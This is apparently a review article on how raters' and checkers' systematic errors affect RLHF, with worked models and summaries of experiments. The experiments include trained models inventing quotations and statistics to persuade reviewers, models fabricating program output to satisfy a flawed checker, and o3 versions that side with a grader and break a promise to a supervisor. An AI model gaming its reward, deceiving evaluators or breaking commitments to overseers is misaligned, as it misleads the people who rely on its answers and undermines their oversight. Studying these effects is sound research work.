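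Ratings can have the same effect as choices. Suppose a developer asks reviewers to approve or reject a large batch of answers, trains the model to imitate the approved ones, and repeats the process with new answers. Assume the model reproduces the mixture of approved answers exactly and reviewers never get better or worse. In the table, 20% of answers are flawed at the start, the false alarm rate stays at 10%, and the average miss rate is 73% in the first round. In the "random" column every flaw has this miss rate, and in the "concentrated" columns half the flaws are easy to catch and half are hard.

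| Rounds of training | Flawed answers, random misses | Flawed answers, concentrated misses | Approval rate, concentrated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 87% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 88% |
| 3 | 12% | 15% | 90% |
| 10 | 3% | 19% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 31% | 92% |

With random misses, each round multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.73/0.90, or 0.81, and flaws gradually disappear. With concentrated misses, the first few rounds look like progress because easy flaws are disappearing. Meanwhile, hard flaws spread because reviewers approve 96% of the answers that have them and only 90% of sound answers. The approval rate rises throughout, as it does with random misses, where it reaches 90% after 20 rounds. A developer who watched only approvals would therefore have trouble telling whether a model was improving or moving towards hard flaws.

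Whether hard flaws become more common in this example depends on the assumption about false alarms. If reviewers who miss a hard flaw raise false alarms as often as they do on sound answers, they approve only about 86% of the flawed answers, and hard flaws slowly become rarer. After 20 rounds, about 5% of answers would still be flawed, compared with 0.05% if the misses were random. In this model, concentrated misses always slow the removal of hard flaws, but they increase the number of these flaws only if something makes the flawed answers more attractive than sound ones. A neater style could do this, as could a lack of the unusual but correct details that trigger false alarms.

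Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their number. Wu (2026) finds in *Aligning to Illusions* that wrong labels damage a reward model far more when they fall on close comparisons. Both conclusions rest on evidence from actual training.

### What the simple model leaves out

All these calculations treat the miss rate as fixed, but a model in training can change it. With 20% flawed answers and unaided reviewers, the average answer loses

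D[p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f] = 0.134D

If the model stopped making errors, the loss would fall to 0.10D, all of it from false alarms. The loss would fall by the same amount if the model made as many errors as before but made them harder to notice, so that reviewers missed 90% of them. If the errors stayed as frequent and as easy to find, but the model learned to avoid half the false alarms, the loss would fall further, to 0.094D. With these numbers, training rewards answers that reviewers don't object to at least as much as correct ones.

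*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves a related result for raters who see only part of what happened. If the behaviour that looks best to them is not actually the best, it makes things look better than they are, sacrifices some real performance to make a good impression, or does both.

A miss rate can also rise because a better model's mistakes are subtler. Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based checker with no answer key that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so its miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. With a false alarm rate of 10%, J would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.07. Anyone who had measured the checker only on the weaker model would have greatly overestimated its usefulness on the stronger one.

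The formulas also use the same penalty for every flaw. In practice, a rater may take off half a point for a misspelt name and five for a dangerous drug dose. Ratings therefore protect users better than one would expect from the miss rate if severe flaws are easier to see, and worse if people mostly catch spelling mistakes.

A real reward model also generalizes from the answers it was trained on to others. If raters catch wrong dates in short biographies, it may learn to penalize wrong dates in long reports, where people would have missed them. This could make the reward more accurate than the labels used to train it. But the reward model may equally learn that raters like confident, tidy prose, and then give high scores to confidently stated mistakes of a kind no rater saw.

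Finally, the simple scaling may not hold, depending on the details of training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that if a checker reverses all the scores for a question with probability ε, the average training signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. They add that this factor is no longer exact when the training method limits the size of each update, as many methods do. Their artificial errors are also redrawn each time the model sees a question, so they don't represent a reviewer who misses the same kind of flaw every time.

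## Experiments that train models on fallible judgements

If training rewards answers that reviewers don't object to, reviewers should miss more errors in a model's answers after training than before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers without knowing whether each came from a model before or after RLHF.

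### More wrong answers approved after training

One task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

The rewards imitated human judgement. For the reading questions, the researchers tried a reward model fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments, and a general one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple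 tests per program. Its correlation with reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between reviewers.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

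| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All verdicts that were wrong, before | All verdicts that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The abstract gives the rise in false approvals as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, and the relative increase in the rate of false approvals was about 60% for both tasks. The share of the models' answers that were correct barely changed, but the share that reviewers approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

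In the first row, reviewers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. About half of the reading answers were correct, which implies that J, the reviewers' catch rate minus their false alarm rate, fell from about 0.14 to −0.17. Under the simple theory, further training on these reviewers' verdicts would make wrong answers more common.

The size of the rise is uncertain. Wen and colleagues calculated false approvals only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and their sampling suggests about 100 of these per comparison. If the verdicts were independent, a 95% interval for the rise would run from roughly 5 to 32 percentage points for programming and 11 to 38 for reading. The direction is more certain, since more than 70% of the reading reviewers and nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. Reviewers didn't put less effort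 into checking those answers. Reading reviewers used their full three minutes on both models' answers, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### Different errors in the same problems

Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained models did it more convincingly. In one answer about the effects of open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong choice with made-up quotations and economic statistics, and the reviewer cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which showed that something was wrong. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler.

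A faulty program from the original model usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, faulty programs could pass all of a reviewer's three to five tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full APPS tests for its problem, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. The original model's program was better organised, so the reviewer could see what was wrong with it. Trained models wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled code, and made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

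This can happen without a model intending to deceive anyone. Training reinforced whatever was rewarded, and a program that fails only on unusual input gets the same reward as a correct one.

A miss rate from an inserted-flaw experiment therefore depends on both the reviewer and the errors, and training changes the errors. Some of the change could come from filtering out errors that are easy to spot. Suppose that 60 of 100 faulty programs have easy bugs, which reviewers miss 10% of the time, and 40 have hard bugs, which they miss 60% of the time. The overall miss rate is 30%. If training fixes 40 of the easy ones, the miss rate among the remaining 60 programs rises to 43%, although the model has improved. But filtering can't fully explain what Wen and colleagues found, because the trained models were not correct more often, and the comparison covered problems they got wrong both before and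 after training. On those problems, the errors after training were harder for reviewers to see.

The researchers also trained models on true correctness, using the answer key or the full set of tests. These models became more accurate, and reviewers' false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity, which bears on whether results for deliberate errors carry over to natural ones. A detector of this kind had been almost perfect on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write insecure code when given a trigger. But it was barely better than guessing on the programs written by the model they had trained themselves.

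### How ordinary the training was

Three minutes isn't enough to read 3,800 words, so reviewers could only search the passage for support, which gave an advantage to arguments with a quotation. Wen and colleagues took the three-minute limit from earlier studies. They point out that companies also use ratings from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on an answer. They acknowledge that they didn't test more or less capable reviewers. Their models also had only about 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

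Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, for which they reviewed the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could score the argument only on whether it sounded right. The model being trained received fewer than 500 tokens of each passage. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 89% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The model that Wen and colleagues started from already chose answer B 88.5% of the time.

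Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check a long text either, and that shortened inputs are common when computing power is scarce. Their critics note that the paper mentions neither feature, and see both as bugs that a company would fix.

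The rerun covered only one of the three settings and involved no human reviewers. A model counted as exploiting the reward if its score rose while its accuracy fell. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. This could also have happened in the rerun with the shortened passages, but only human verdicts could show whether it did.

The two experiments conflict less than the dispute suggests. A judge who never sees the passage is like a reviewer who misses almost every factual error, so training rewards persuasive writing. When the judge can check the facts and the model can find them, answering correctly is a good way to earn the reward. Real raters are somewhere in between, so the 24-point rise shouldn't be treated as an estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF.

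This criticism applies less to the programming result. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a limit on program length might have encouraged dense code, but they didn't retrain a model for this task. Another weakness is that the model was trained on a two-test reward that the original researchers designed to imitate a hurried programmer, not on reviewers' verdicts.

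### Reversing a known share of preferences

Other researchers control the error rate directly. They take a set of preferences, reverse some of them and train a model on the result.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small language model directly on preference labels for summaries and chatbot replies. They treated a large scoring model's preferences as correct, so they knew which labels were wrong. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time, and it did worse than the original only when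 the labels were completely random.

This agrees well with the theory for random errors. Under the bound from the previous section, labels with a 20% error rate require about 3 times as much data as perfect labels, those with a 40% rate 25 times as much, and those with a 45% rate 100 times as much. With a fixed amount of data, performance should fall slowly at first and then steeply as the error rate rises.

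Wu reversed some labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, and trained reward models on the altered data. Reversing about 16% of labels at random halved a small reward model's average score difference between better and worse replies. Halving it for a larger model took 33%, and theory predicts 25% for weak preferences. Wu also reversed 30% of labels chosen by how clear the preference was. Reversing the pairs with the clearest preferences flipped 23% of the smaller model's own preferences, while reversing the closest pairs flipped 40%, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong.

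Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the type of error made little difference, even though one type fell mostly on close pairs. The likely reason is that their close pairs were wrong at most about half the time, so the true preference was never in the minority. Wu reversed every selected pair, so those labels consistently favoured the worse answer. In theory, more data can overcome the errors in Gao's experiment but not those in Wu's.

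A developer could easily overlook this damage. With 10% of labels reversed, the reward model's accuracy on other pairs fell by less than a percentage point. Wu also had reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies. A model trained with half its labels reversed picked no better than chance, yet its scores for the chosen replies kept rising as the number of options grew. Its scores also correlated more strongly with length (0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels), so it had learned some preference for longer replies even though it hadn't learned to judge quality.

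The percentages in such experiments aren't always comparable, because some experiments reverse labels and others replace them with random ones. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half of the labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used random labels. On a standard test where guessing gives about 0.5, a reward model scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced, 0.757 with half replaced, and 0.532 with all replaced.

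Estimating which labels are likely to be wrong can reduce the harm they do in training. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a preference label was reversed depended on the answers being compared. As more labels were reversed, two standard methods of training on preferences quickly lost performance, while a method that estimated each label's chance of being wrong lost less.

### How many real preferences are wrong

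Estimates of the error rate in the same real preference data differ, and it matters a great deal whether the rate is 20% or 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels that did not match its model's judgements, and a chatbot trained on the altered labels improved more than one trained on the originals. Participants in a study by Wu disagreed with the existing labels 44% of the time.

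These figures aren't miss rates, because people can disagree about which reply is better without either overlooking an error, and a model that disagrees with a human label may be the one that's wrong. But if a third or more of the labels are wrong, training is close to the range where Gao and colleagues found that small increases in error do a lot of harm.

Quality checks that ask raters to explain their choices may not reveal the wrong ones. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and explain each choice on the next page. In 200 cases, that page showed the reply they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They noticed only 9% of the time. One participant had rejected a reply that called Lucifer a planet and chosen one about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the next page showed the rejected reply, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The page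 didn't show the two replies side by side, so the 9% figure measures memory for a choice more than the ability to find errors.

### Systematic errors in automatic checks

Much of the newer research adds errors to an automatic checker instead of to human labels. Researchers can then use tasks with known answers, which makes it easy to see whether the model has really improved.

When the errors are random, the results mostly match the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python and flipped its rewards at random. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as they had predicted.

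*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a harsher kind of error, replacing the correct answer to each of a random set of questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. Corrupting up to 30% of questions had little effect in most settings. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% corrupted, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. Training on a corrupted question always rewards a wrong answer, so the models that tolerated the corruption must have learned something from the other questions that carried over. The simple formulas omit this effect because they treat each question separately.

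Egashira and colleagues gave two models long sums with decimals and built specific blind spots into the checker. Random errors only slowed learning. So did a checker that wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid the format. Wrongful approvals had quite different effects:

| What the checker wrongly approved | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers close to the correct one | It rose, then levelled off too low |
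| Any answer containing "Certainly" | It rose, then levelled off too low |
| Any answer containing "python" | It collapsed almost to zero |

In the first case, the checker was approving nearly every wrong answer by about the fiftieth training step, so training then put little pressure on the models to improve further. The two trigger words had different effects because the models used them differently. They could put "Certainly" at the start of otherwise sound working, but to use "python" they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

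The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome, and accuracy could collapse even when the checker initially approved very few wrong answers. A single miss rate is therefore a poor way to judge a reviewer. A rater who accepts anything that looks like program output might miss few errors in a test but do more harm over a long training run than one who misses more errors at random.

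Training with checkers that have naturally occurring gaps has caused less harm so far. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) preregistered its predictions, then trained three families of models on programming problems with weak tests. Wrong programs that passed the tests became less common in one family, and their share stayed flat in the other two, whereas the theory for random errors predicts that they eventually disappear. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable subset of tasks.

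Nobody appears to have run the most direct version of these experiments. Researchers would insert flaws to measure which kinds a group of raters misses, train a model on the same raters' judgements, and check whether those kinds become more common in the model's output.

### Models that follow the grader

Training could also lead a model to work out what its grader will reward and aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of the research group Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

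The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In the first copy's documents, an automatic grader rewarded single quotation marks in code, while company leaders preferred double ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leaders'. The two preferences had to conflict because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as what users wanted too.

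On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Behavior changed much less between versions when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

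This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can come to depend more on what it believes the grader rewards, but it is weak evidence about human raters. The grader in the documents was a program, the model was not learning from people's ratings during the run, and nobody measured whether it knew which errors people overlook. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chatbot trained with RLHF might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, but they tested mostly coding tasks. The late version was also much more sensitive than the early one to what the grader supposedly rewarded in a task about falsifying regulatory reports.

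If the effect extends to raters, the problem would differ from the one Wen and colleagues studied. Their models could have picked up habits that happened to win approval without learning anything about the raters. A model that had learned what raters check could adjust to a new kind of rater or a new task without first being rewarded for the habits that win approval there.

### Where human judgement still enters

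No leading laboratory appears to have published what share of its post-training relies on human ratings. The balance depends on the task. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers the dominant method for mathematical reasoning, and says its main attraction is that it needs no human labelling. OpenAI's researchers describe automatic graders in the o3 run and model reviewers that help train its coding models. Human preferences matter more for style and open-ended answers, according to Lambert's textbook. These sources aren't enough to estimate a percentage, and the o3 run is only part of how OpenAI prepares a model for release.

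Automatic checks also depend on a trusted key or test that people wrote or approved. Gupta and Joshi divide these checks into programs that compare a final answer with a key, programs that run code or check a proof, and models that compare an answer with a reference. A check of the final answer alone will approve a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, but that approval is an error only if the developer cares about the reasoning.

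A mistake in a test can do more harm than a rater's mistake. Suppose the person writing tests for the "/safedir" program doesn't think of "/safedir_old", so no test catches a program that opens files there. Every program with that bug then gets full reward whenever the problem comes up, which is the kind of systematic approval that Egashira and colleagues found most damaging. A rater who overlooks the bug gets one label wrong, and the next rater may catch it.

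Rubrics, the lists of criteria a model uses to grade answers, have the same weakness. If a rubric for medical summaries covers errors in the listed drugs but not missing allergies, a grader can apply it perfectly and still approve a summary with a dangerous omission.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that model graders can favour an answer for its length or position, and that a model may repeat its errors when it judges its own work. Model graders, like people, can also give in to social pressure. When Wu told model judges to explain a choice they had actually made but pushed them to change their minds, the typical judge gave in 91% of the time.

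Developers can check a grader against human verdicts, but the flaws people miss distort the check. Suppose people catch 60 of 100 flawed answers. Grader A flags the same 60. Grader B flags 90, of which people caught 54 and missed 36. People agree with A on all 100 answers and with B on only 58, so a developer who chooses by agreement will pick A, the worse grader, and count the 36 flawed answers that only B caught as false alarms. Testing both graders on answers with inserted flaws would rank B above A, because the score would not depend on what people noticed.
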